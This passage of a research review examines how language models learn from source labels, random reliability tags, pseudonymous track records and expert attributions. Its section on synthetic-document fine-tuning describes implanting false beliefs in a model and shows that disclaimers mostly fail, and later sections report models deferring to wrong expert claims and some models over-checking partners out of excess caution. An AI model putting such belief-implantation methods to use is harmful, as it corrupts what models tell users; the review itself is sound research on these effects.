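There is no settled explanation. The one with the most evidence behind it concerns gradients. For a single training example, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Write g(d) for the gradient of a definition, g(q) for the gradient of a question about the same alias, and η for the size of the training step. A small step on the definition changes the error on the question by about

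−η g(d) · g(q)

When the two gradients are long and point in similar directions, the change is large, and learning the definition also teaches the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the definition without answering any better.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage makes the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align better with the gradients of their questions. They tested this on the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of their questions, and they were also larger.

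This measurement nearly restates the effect, because a definition that improves the answers must have a gradient that aligns with theirs. The hypothesis therefore also has to explain the alignment. The proposed cause is that small-batch training tends to settle where different batches move the parameters in similar directions, and that aligning a true definition with its questions does less harm than aligning a false one. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect, and they did. But they also lowered the model's overall performance, which alone could have narrowed the gap.

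The selective-retrieval hypothesis is that the model stores both kinds of definition but, when it answers, retrieves only those that came with the reliable tag. This would presumably require some trace of the tag as it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for one by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it processed a question. The classifier could not identify which tag an alias had come with, or even whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded only when the definitions put the alias before the tag. Since the effect also appears in the standard order, with the tag first, the researchers conclude that selective retrieval is wrong or at least incomplete.

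A simpler suggestion is that the model learned to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". That would explain how it interprets a tagged sentence when it reads one. It is less clear why this would change what the model learns from the sentence, since nothing in the second stage rewards different answers about the two groups. The researchers also trained a model on literal statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a given person. The "is" statements had more influence on questions asking for the alias's name, but not on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. Training a model on a denial can apparently leave it answering as if the denied claim were true.

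### Domain names and what a model stores

A label could also be useful without indicating whether a text is true, by directing a model's limited storage towards text worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this in pretraining. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on these biographies alone. Because they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could estimate how much each model had stored. It was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

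The researchers then mixed in junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. It described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The remaining eighth described the people whose facts the researchers wanted the model to learn. In some runs, every useful biography began with the same special token, a unit of text that appeared nowhere in the junk.

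| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Storage lost, compared with 100 meetings and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 20-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 7/8 junk, token on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| 7/8 junk, token on useful text | 300 | none |
| 7/8 highly repetitive text | 100 | none |

At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters would hold roughly 100 million bits of useful knowledge without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. The model also needed less training to recover with the token. It recovered fully after about 24 times as much training as the junk-free run needed, whereas without the token it was still short by a factor of 1.3 after 80 times as much.

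Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. They stress that the model learns from the data which domains are good, without being told. But the token was a cleaner signal than any web domain, because it marked all the useful text and none of the junk. A real collection has many domains, most of them mixed in quality, and some have too few pages for a model to learn anything about them.

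The junk in this experiment was also no less true than the useful text. Both consisted of invented biographies, and the useful ones differed only in being repeated many times. The row for repetitive text also shows that repetition mattered, because filler that described only 1,000 people over and over did not harm the model's learning. So the token marked where facts recur, and a domain that repeated the same falsehoods thousands of times would presumably get the same benefit. The result supports using domain labels to help a model store more from a chosen part of the data. It gives no reason to think that a model would use them to sort true claims from false ones, which is what the random-tag experiment tested.

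### Training on documents marked as false

Both of those experiments used small models or artificial data. A later one used a model with 70 billion parameters and realistic documents, and labels mattered much less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 believe false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, they had another AI model write 40,000 documents as if it were true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some of the facts were conceivable, such as a golfer turning down a move to another league in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

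The researchers then varied the sources inside the documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, and another attributed them to believable invented ones. A third named no people or institutions and gave no other sign of credibility. All three versions produced about the same level of belief. This is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison of the real-name and no-label policies in training.

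The design gave names little chance to matter, though. All 40,000 documents agreed, so there was no conflict for a name to help settle. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were already enough to produce high levels of belief on the simpler tests, so naming a famous institution in 40,000 probably couldn't raise belief much further. A better test would include a few hundred documents on each side of a disputed fact.

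Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the model's belief on some measures, most clearly when it had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions of the world. Technical wording may signal authority even after names are removed. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the descriptions in the test were technical, so the drop may have had little to do with authority.

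Slocum and colleagues then marked the documents as false. One version began every document with a sentence saying that somebody had planted it in the training data to make models believe something untrue. Another added a summary that identified the false parts, and a third announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised the content as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

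One kind of marking did work: an instruction at the start of a conversation saying that the facts below were false and that the model must pretend they were true. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began this way instead of on documents, and when they removed the instruction after training, the model did not believe the facts. The same instruction above a document helped only partly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the material in the conversations as part of a role, so training changed how it plays that role but not its ordinary answers.

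Informal results from the LessWrong user gabeorosan point the same way. He or she reports fine-tuning runs in which a bare statement that the document was false had little effect, while attributing the document to a known fiction author or adding a credible expert's denial significantly lowered belief. These are one person's runs, so they are weak evidence on their own, but a fiction author's name resembles the instruction to pretend, since both indicate what kind of text follows. Models have been trained on far more fiction under novelists' names than documents that open with a statement that they are false and then make a long case that they are true.

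The expert's denial suggests that credibility can affect learning when a named person disputes a claim, even though famous names made no difference when every document supported one. Both results would make sense if labels matter mainly when sources disagree, as the argument for naming sources implies. This needs a controlled test before anyone relies on it.

### Absorbing a claim and judging its source

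Learning more from a source with a good record is a different ability from reasoning about whether a source deserves belief. Arguments for naming sources often conflate the two, but the training experiments make it possible to separate them. A person usually does both at once, while a model can do either with little sign of the other.

In the random-tag experiment, the model absorbed more from text with the reliable tag, but the researchers could find no trace, when it answered, of which tag an alias had come with. Such a model may be unable to explain why it holds a belief, or to withdraw the belief if its source turns out to be a fraud. Llama, by contrast, could judge a disclaimer well when asked, but in training it still absorbed the plausible claims the disclaimer applied to.

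*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the random-tag result in terms closer to reasoning. It treats each source's reliability as a hypothesis and the answers in the training data as evidence, and says the model infers the hypothesis that best explains that evidence. The result fits this account, but it would fit equally well if training merely made gradients line up for one tag, without the model ever assessing a source. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling the trained model in the prompt that the reliable tag had been a hoax all along, then checking whether it stopped believing what it had learned from text with that tag. The closest existing test gave a discouraging result. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but belief in the implanted facts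 fell only slightly.

Most evidence about how models reason about sources comes from experiments with prompts. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measures whether models discount untrustworthy sources when the prompt shows where each text comes from. The models' ranking of the sources closely matched the researchers' own, which suggests that ordinary pretraining had taught the models something about which sources are reliable. Yet recent models did poorly on the tasks, which were simple and involved at most two relevant sources. A model can therefore rank one source above another and still fail to act on that ranking. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to Ashkinaze and colleagues' work on real news outlets.

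Training can also teach a model to trust a new label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated first inside a special tag. The aim was for the model to treat any new fact tagged this way in a prompt as something it had learned in pretraining. The method worked almost as well as training on each fact separately in some tests but fell short in others, and the rate of belief kept rising as the researchers added more facts to the training data.

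That may also be why the random tags worked and the disclaimers mostly didn't. In the first stage of the random-tag experiment, other training examples contradicted the definitions under the unreliable tag, so taking those definitions at face value made the model worse at predicting the answers. The documents with disclaimers came with no such examples. They all repeated the same story, so believing it didn't make the model's predictions worse, even though it was labelled false. The two experiments also differ in model size and in the number of documents per fact, so this explanation is a guess. A combined experiment could test it by training a large model first on disclaimed documents whose claims other documents refute, then on new disclaimed documents with no refutation, and checking whether the disclaimer now keeps the model from believing the new claims.

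If the guess is right, a developer who wants a model to use source names when judging claims should keep the names on claims that the rest of the training data can confirm or refute, because the model can learn from those how reliable each source is. If a name appears only on claims that can't be checked, the model would learn nothing about that source's reliability, even though the name is most useful for judging such claims. The developer would also have to consider how the model performs once the labels are gone, and accept that it will learn the few errors of a source with an excellent record along with the correct claims.

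## The case for stable pseudonyms with a track record

A model can learn which sources are reliable without seeing their real names. In the random-tag experiment, a tag of six meaningless characters was enough for this. The stable-pseudonym policy builds on that result by hiding a source's fame, profession and employer while keeping its past answers linked.

Stable pseudonyms keep some of the benefits of both hiding and naming sources. A reader cannot defer to "Source 7" because of a professorship, so any trust in it has to come from its record. The reader can also tell Source 7 from Source 12, and so does not have to treat them as equally reliable. Models may also be inclined to use records this way, since a peer's record had more influence than its title in Batra and colleagues' debates.

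The main drawback is a slow start, because a new pseudonym has no reputation. The delay depends on how much the sources differ in quality. In the worked example, where good and poor sources were far apart, the reader's score rises from 69% after one past answer to 72% after three and 73.5% after five, close to the 75% possible with full knowledge. Sources of more similar quality take longer to tell apart. After five answers each, a source with 60% reliability will have at least as many correct answers as one with 90% reliability about 21% of the time.

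### Estimating reliability without an answer key

These figures assume that somebody has checked the past answers against the truth, and often nobody has. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when the true response is unavailable.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer the same long list of yes/no questions. They are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally common whether the right answer is yes or no. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls this simplified setup the one-coin model. The reader sees the answers but does not know which are right.

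The reader can first treat the majority answer to each question as correct and mark the sources against it. This gives A 88%, B 86% and C 70%. The scores for B and C are too high, because each source's own answers help decide the majority. Next, the reader estimates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to sources with higher scores, and marks every source again using those probabilities. This second round gives 86%, 84% and 63%. Further rounds gradually bring the estimates to the true values, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

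With three sources, the reader can also find the answer directly. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the share of questions on which they agree, and r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities, then

2a − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a more general version of this relation. In the example, A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, so the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives

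(2r_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C. The negative square roots fit the data equally well, and would mean the sources are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. The reader cannot rule this out from agreement alone and has to assume, as Parisi and colleagues do, that most sources are better than chance.

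Given these estimates, the reader should follow A on yes/no questions even when B and C both disagree with it, instead of taking a majority vote. An answer from A shifts the log-odds by 2.20, compared with 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C, or 1.79 for B and C together. Following A scores 90%, while a majority vote scores 87.6%.

If the identifiers are removed and the three answers to each question are shuffled, the reader can still count how often the sources are unanimous (44% of questions) and how often they split two to one (56%). But if the right answer is yes half the time, three equally good sources, each right about 75% of the time, would produce exactly the same counts, so even more questions would not help the reader discover that A is the best source. The reader also can't pick out A's answer when the other two outvote it.

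Keeping the identifiers makes the estimate possible, but the estimate still takes a lot of data. Over 100 questions, an agreement rate near 56% has a standard error of about 5 points, almost as large as the 6 points by which B and C's agreement exceeds chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that a related method recovers the accuracies as the number of questions grows, if the sources err independently.

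The formula can be badly wrong when sources aren't independent. Suppose B and C are copies of one source that is right 60% of the time, while A is still right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 58% of questions. The formula then rates the copies as right 100% of the time and A as right only 58%.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models frequently agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same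 wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Parisi and colleagues' method tolerates a small group of colluding sources better than a majority vote does, but a group of similar models may not be small. A track record is safer if it is based on past answers that somebody has graded or that the reader can judge for itself.

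### Models that saw a record and barely used it

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can use a record that they have to judge for themselves. In their diagnostic experiment, a model received a question, two peers' current answers, and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. They trained small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. In one version the model saw the peers' current answers without their reasoning, and in another it saw both.

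A model could score 100% by copying the peer with the better track record. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 86.5% on the Math500 problems when it saw the reasoning, compared with 64.9% when trained and tested without peers.

That improvement could have come from the record or from the current answers. The Flip test checks which by swapping the two peers' roles on the current question only, so the peer with a perfect record gives a wrong answer and the other gives a right one. A model that relies on the record should do much worse. In a further test, both peers are wrong. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B, including those on the LiveCode programming tasks, were as follows.

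| Task and what the model saw | Normal | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500, with reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| LiveCode, with reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

When the model saw the peers' reasoning, swapping the peers made little difference. The Math500 scores fit a test set of about 37 questions, so the fall from 86.5% to 81.1% would be a difference of two questions. When the model saw only the peers' answers, it did somewhat worse after the swap, so it may have used their track record a little.

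A model that could check the answers could reasonably ignore the track record. The last column suggests that this model mostly chose between its peers' answers instead of checking them. When both peers were wrong on Math500, it scored 48.7%, about 16 points less than the version trained without peers. This may be because one of the two peers was always right during training, so the model never had to reject both.

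### Separating the record from the question

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the peers' past answers. It writes a profile of how reliable each peer is and, in the main version, names the most trustworthy one. In the second, it sees the profile, the current question and the peers' current answers, but not their past answers. Because the model names a peer before it sees the current answers, a persuasive one cannot influence its choice.

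In the first stage, the model earns 1 point if it names the reliable peer and 0 otherwise, and in the second it earns a separate reward for a correct final answer. The researchers compared this model with a single-stage model and with a two-stage model rewarded only for its final answer.

| Qwen 2.5-3B, what it saw | One stage | Two stages, final-answer reward | Two stages, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
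| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Math500, with reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| LiveCode, with reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

A model with 3 billion parameters could score 100% without mastering the mathematics, by finding the peer that was always right and copying it.

The separation matters as much as the extra reward. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a single-stage model for naming the reliable peer, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 (answers only) and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode. In training, the reliable peer was also the one whose current answer was right, so the model could earn the reward by using cues in the current answers and ignoring the history. They report that it learned such a shortcut.

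The peers in these experiments have ordinary first names, such as Jack and Mary, but the names work as pseudonyms. The researchers pick the reliable peer afresh for each question, so a model cannot learn during training that George is usually right. The history does not show the correct answers either. In one example, the peers gave four different dates for the first day of spring, and only George chose 21 March. A model that knows the date can credit George, but agreement among the peers would not help.

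A model can build an accurate record of which peers are reliable only on questions it can partly answer itself. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, Qwen 3-4B picked out the reliable peer from a group of four at least 96.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, it did so about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Stronger models picked the reliable peer at least 85% of the time on GPQA. The weaker models' records were therefore least accurate on the subject where they most needed help.

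### Results with four peers

The main experiments used four peers in two settings. In the natural setting, the peers were four different models, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. In the adversarial setting, a single model wrote confident arguments for the right answer and for three wrong ones, and the peer with the right answer had always been right before. The table shows the adversarial results for the version that names a peer, when the model being tested could read the peers' reasoning.

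| Model | MMLU-Pro, no history | MMLU-Pro, two stages | GPQA, no history | GPQA, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 78.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
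| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 98.9% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Every model improved, by an average of about 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 7 on GPQA. In the natural setting, the average gain was about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and zero on GPQA. The strong peer in that setting also made mistakes, and the best readers were already about as good as it was. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could learn little from a peer that was another copy of itself.

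The test sets had only 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, so one question is worth 1.1 or 2.5 points and many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The differences in the adversarial setting are consistently in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single row. But one peer was strong by design in both settings, and in the adversarial one that peer's record was perfect. This probably explains why two past questions worked almost as well as five. Peers who are right 90% and 60% of the time would be much harder to tell apart.

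Most of these results come from prompting alone, because the researchers trained only the two smallest models and gave the other six just the two-stage instructions. With these instructions, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro with or without training, but training raised its GPQA score from 57.5% to 70.0%. Stating the record separately may therefore be enough when a model can already judge past answers, and training may help more when it cannot.

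### When a trusted source turns wrong

Relying on peers' track records can make a model less accurate. Zhou and colleagues repeated the Flip test after the remedy, this time with four peers on MMLU-Pro. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the peers' answers and wrote a free-form profile, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, below the 85.6% it scored with no peers. When it had to name one peer, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.7%. With a free-form profile, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, possibly because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully.

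Zhou and colleagues take the drops in accuracy as a sign that the remedy works, because they show that the models now rely on the record. The drops also measure how much accuracy a model loses if a trusted source fails, which a developer can weigh against the gain. With no history, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on these questions. The free-form profile raised that score by about 12 points when the trusted peer stayed reliable and lowered it by about 38 when the peer did not. Using the record would therefore improve overall accuracy unless the peers swapped on more than about a quarter of questions. On GPQA, where accuracy with the version that names a peer fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, the limit is about 16%. These limits assume that failures are random. A source that chose when to mislead could do more damage by saving its errors for the most important questions.

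The researchers also tried showing the model its own independent answer alongside its peers' answers in the second stage. On GPQA questions where every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% to 55.0% with answers only, and from 50.0% to 70.0% with reasoning. Both improved scores were still well below the 90.0% it scored alone.

Another approach is to let old evidence fade. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a running record for each peer outside the language model and update it after every marked answer. For a new question x, a peer's score is a sum over its past answers:

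score(x) = η Σ c · γ^age · similarity²

Here c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and age is the number of updates since that answer. The factor γ, which is below 1, makes older answers count for less, and η sets the size of each update. Similarity measures how closely the old question resembles the new one. If γ is 0.9 and all the questions are alike, six wrong answers would erase the score a peer earned from twenty right answers in a row, whereas without this fading it would take twenty.

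This record helped when it pointed clearly to one peer. In a test where 90% of the evidence favoured a different peer from the usual one, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 63.9% to 75.5%. When the evidence was evenly split, it lowered the model's accuracy from 66.2% to 63.2%, and accuracy also fell for three of the other four models. A system that relies on records therefore needs a way to detect when a record is uninformative and go back to judging the answers.

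### Turning a record into a decision

Models without such a built-in rule do not always simply count the successes and failures in a record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put agents in a survival game with a teammate known only as D. Checking D's work cost a coin, and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. After their teammates had played reliably for a while, four of the six models checked them 60–85% less than the same models did with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3.

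The timing of D's failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D. When the two failures were far apart, the share was 24%, even though the second was more recent. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 mostly checked D, while Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the team, including teammates who had made no mistakes. A stable pseudonym lets a reader blame the right source, but some models do not use it that way. Each failure pattern had only ten runs, so the finer differences between models are uncertain.

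A model that accurately estimates a partner's reliability must also decide how to act on that estimate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner, and calculated the cheapest choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Many of the other models' errors came from excessive caution, such as paying for a test that could not change the decision.

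In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also told the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. For such a model, a better track record would solve only part of the problem. As in Chen's game, the evidence was in the prompt and the test involved no training.

### Whether trust carries over to other subjects

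A real name often comes with a title, such as "clinical nurse specialist", that indicates what the source knows about. A pseudonym hides this, so a reader who has seen Source 7 forecast the weather well must guess whether to believe it about medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tested how models make that guess, using two fictional villagers, Oren and Teo. Each prompt contained a log of both villagers' weekly yes/no forecasts about a river over 20 weeks. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10, and the study varied which of them was more accurate.

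The models then rated how likely claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Some claims were new river forecasts, and others explained events in the village by a natural cause, such as a fever that began in the goat pens, or a spiritual one, such as a fever sent by the spirits of a burial ground. The table shows how many points higher a claim scored when the better forecaster made it.

| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
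|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The rule for estimating reliability from a record gives a rough standard for judging the forecasts. With starting values of 1, the better record shifts the log-odds by log(19/3), or 1.85, and the worse one doesn't shift them. For a forecast that starts at 50%, this makes a difference of about 36 percentage points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to that difference, and Llama used the record much less.

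Good forecasts do not prove that someone understands fevers, so the explanations have no comparable standard. Five models still gave the better forecaster substantial extra credit on natural causes, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave about as much there as on the forecasts. This would be too generous if a source's skill is narrow.

The results for spiritual causes might be near zero only because the models rated these claims too implausible for any endorsement to help. The study checked this by telling each model that it had always lived in the village and that spirits existed there. Spiritual claims then started between 26 and 63 points. Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave the record more weight on natural causes, but the difference disappeared in Qwen. The result is suggestive at best, because the models may have been role-playing believers and the test used only eight pairs of explanations.

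A source's explanation of its track record can also affect how much a model trusts it on other topics. When the better forecaster attributed his forecasts to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, all six models extended less extra trust to him on natural causes. Sonnet's extra trust fell from 22.9 points to 7.9, although the log of forecasts was the same. Even with pseudonyms, then, a model can use more than the record to judge sources if they can describe themselves in their messages. A developer might have to remove those descriptions along with the names.

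A developer could instead keep a separate record for each subject, but each record would then contain fewer answers. The similarity term in Feng and colleagues' score is a compromise that gives partial weight to answers on related questions. They trained their system on mathematics, document-based questions and programming, then tested it on six other benchmarks, where it still received marked answers. Votes weighted by the records scored about 61%, compared with 59.1% for an unweighted majority and 57.5% for always following the best single peer.

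## Do models follow the label instead of the content?

Most source labels give a model much less to reason from than a track record does, often just a job title, a nationality or the words "another AI". To measure a label's effect, researchers keep a claim the same and change who supposedly made it. A change in the model's judgement isn't necessarily a mistake, because an expert's word can be good evidence. Nearly all of these experiments change only the prompt. The exceptions are a reward-training experiment by Guo and colleagues and a test that alters a model's internal activity as it answers.

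### The same statement under different authors

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested four models from early 2025 or before: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Deepseek Reasoner from China and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short opinion statements on each of 24 topics, such as mask rules, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement, on a scale from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to one of the four models, an unspecified language model, "a person", or a person from China, France or the US. This produced 192,000 ratings.

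When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing them to "a person" or an unspecified language model changed a model's average by less than 1 point. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models, with the largest drop, 6.2 points, in Deepseek. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for Deepseek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. These subjects cover three of the 24 topics but account for about half of Deepseek's overall drop.

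Germani and Spitale argue that the models judge a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold, and the models' explanations suggest this rather than ordinary distrust. Deepseek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a case for universal public healthcare at 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. The results across topics also fit this explanation. Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, Deepseek and Mistral agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones.

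If that is right, the label led the models to rate whether the statement suited its author instead of whether it was sound. That is a poor use of a label, since someone who departs from their government's position is, if anything, more likely to mean it. But the statements were opinions that couldn't be checked against correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the labels made the ratings more or less accurate. The ratings also started near the top of the scale, which left much more room for labels to lower them than to raise them.

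The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source. A difference between the answers would show that the label had an effect, but not which answer is better. A release on idw, a German science news service, also suggests asking for separate scores for evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. This may keep the model focused on the content, but the experiment did not test it.

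### Right answers abandoned for an expert

Questions with known answers show whether a label helps or harms. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu). Each model answered every question 11 times, once unchanged and ten times with an extra sentence, for a total of 220,000 answers. In seven of those ten versions, the extra sentence attributed the same wrong option to some source, as in "A subject expert chose option C".

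A model that gives a wrong answer after such a sentence might have given it anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore counted only the questions a model had answered correctly without the sentence, and measured how often it switched to the wrong option. Across all models and languages, the rate was 41.1% when the source was an expert and 12.5% when it was "most people who saw this question". The table shows each model's rates. The last three columns are for a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

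| Model | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

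The expert had the most influence on every model, but the ranking of the other sources varied between models. Wording may explain some of the differences, because the student "guessed" an option while the other sources "chose" one. The expert and the majority both "chose", so the difference in verbs doesn't affect that comparison, although the researchers tried only one wording for each source.

Rates of a few per cent are hard to interpret because some could reflect ordinary instability in the models' answers. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence saying that the question came from an evaluation set, but they did not report how often models then switched to the same wrong option. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning.

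### When following an expert is rational

Switching to a wrong answer can be reasonable. The prompt shows that a source disagrees with the model, but not that the researchers chose a wrong option on purpose. The model therefore has to choose between its own answer and the source's based on which is more likely to be right.

Under the Bayesian rule, a model that gives its own answer probability p, spreads the rest evenly over the other options, and accepts the source's stated reliability r should switch when r is greater than p. The four models were right on 43% to 59% of the questions without any cue, so they should rarely follow a 20% source and should follow a 90% source unless they are more than 90% sure of their own answer. Gemma came closest, following the 20% source 1.3% of the time and the 90% source 58.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the stated figure, which protected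 it here but would also keep it from benefiting from a source that really was right 90% of the time. Qwen followed all three sources about equally often, which no level of confidence can justify.

All four models also followed "a subject expert" more often than a source that was right 90% of the time, though the confidence intervals overlap for three of them. Either the models treat experts as right more than 90% of the time, or the word "expert" influences them apart from the accuracy it implies.

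Ravikiran and Vohra also tested sentences that attributed the *right* answer to an expert, so we can estimate how much deference helps as well as how much it hurts. The models scored 84.9% when the expert was right, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 49.9% after the irrelevant sentence. On these figures, hearing from an expert improves a model's accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the models would score about 79%, which is much better than they did alone. They would score 90% if they copied the expert every time, so by that standard they deferred too little.

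This estimate probably overstates how well deference works. The researchers picked the wrong options at random, whereas a real expert's mistakes would tend to be more plausible and harder to reject. Deference also depends on the expert being real, and a model usually has no evidence of that except the prompt.

Deference makes most sense on questions that are hard for the model, and some evidence suggests that the models deferred more on these. A model switched from its right answer to a source's wrong one 6.6% of the time on English questions that the other three models had all answered correctly, and 27.8% of the time on those that none of them had answered correctly, though the second figure is imprecise.

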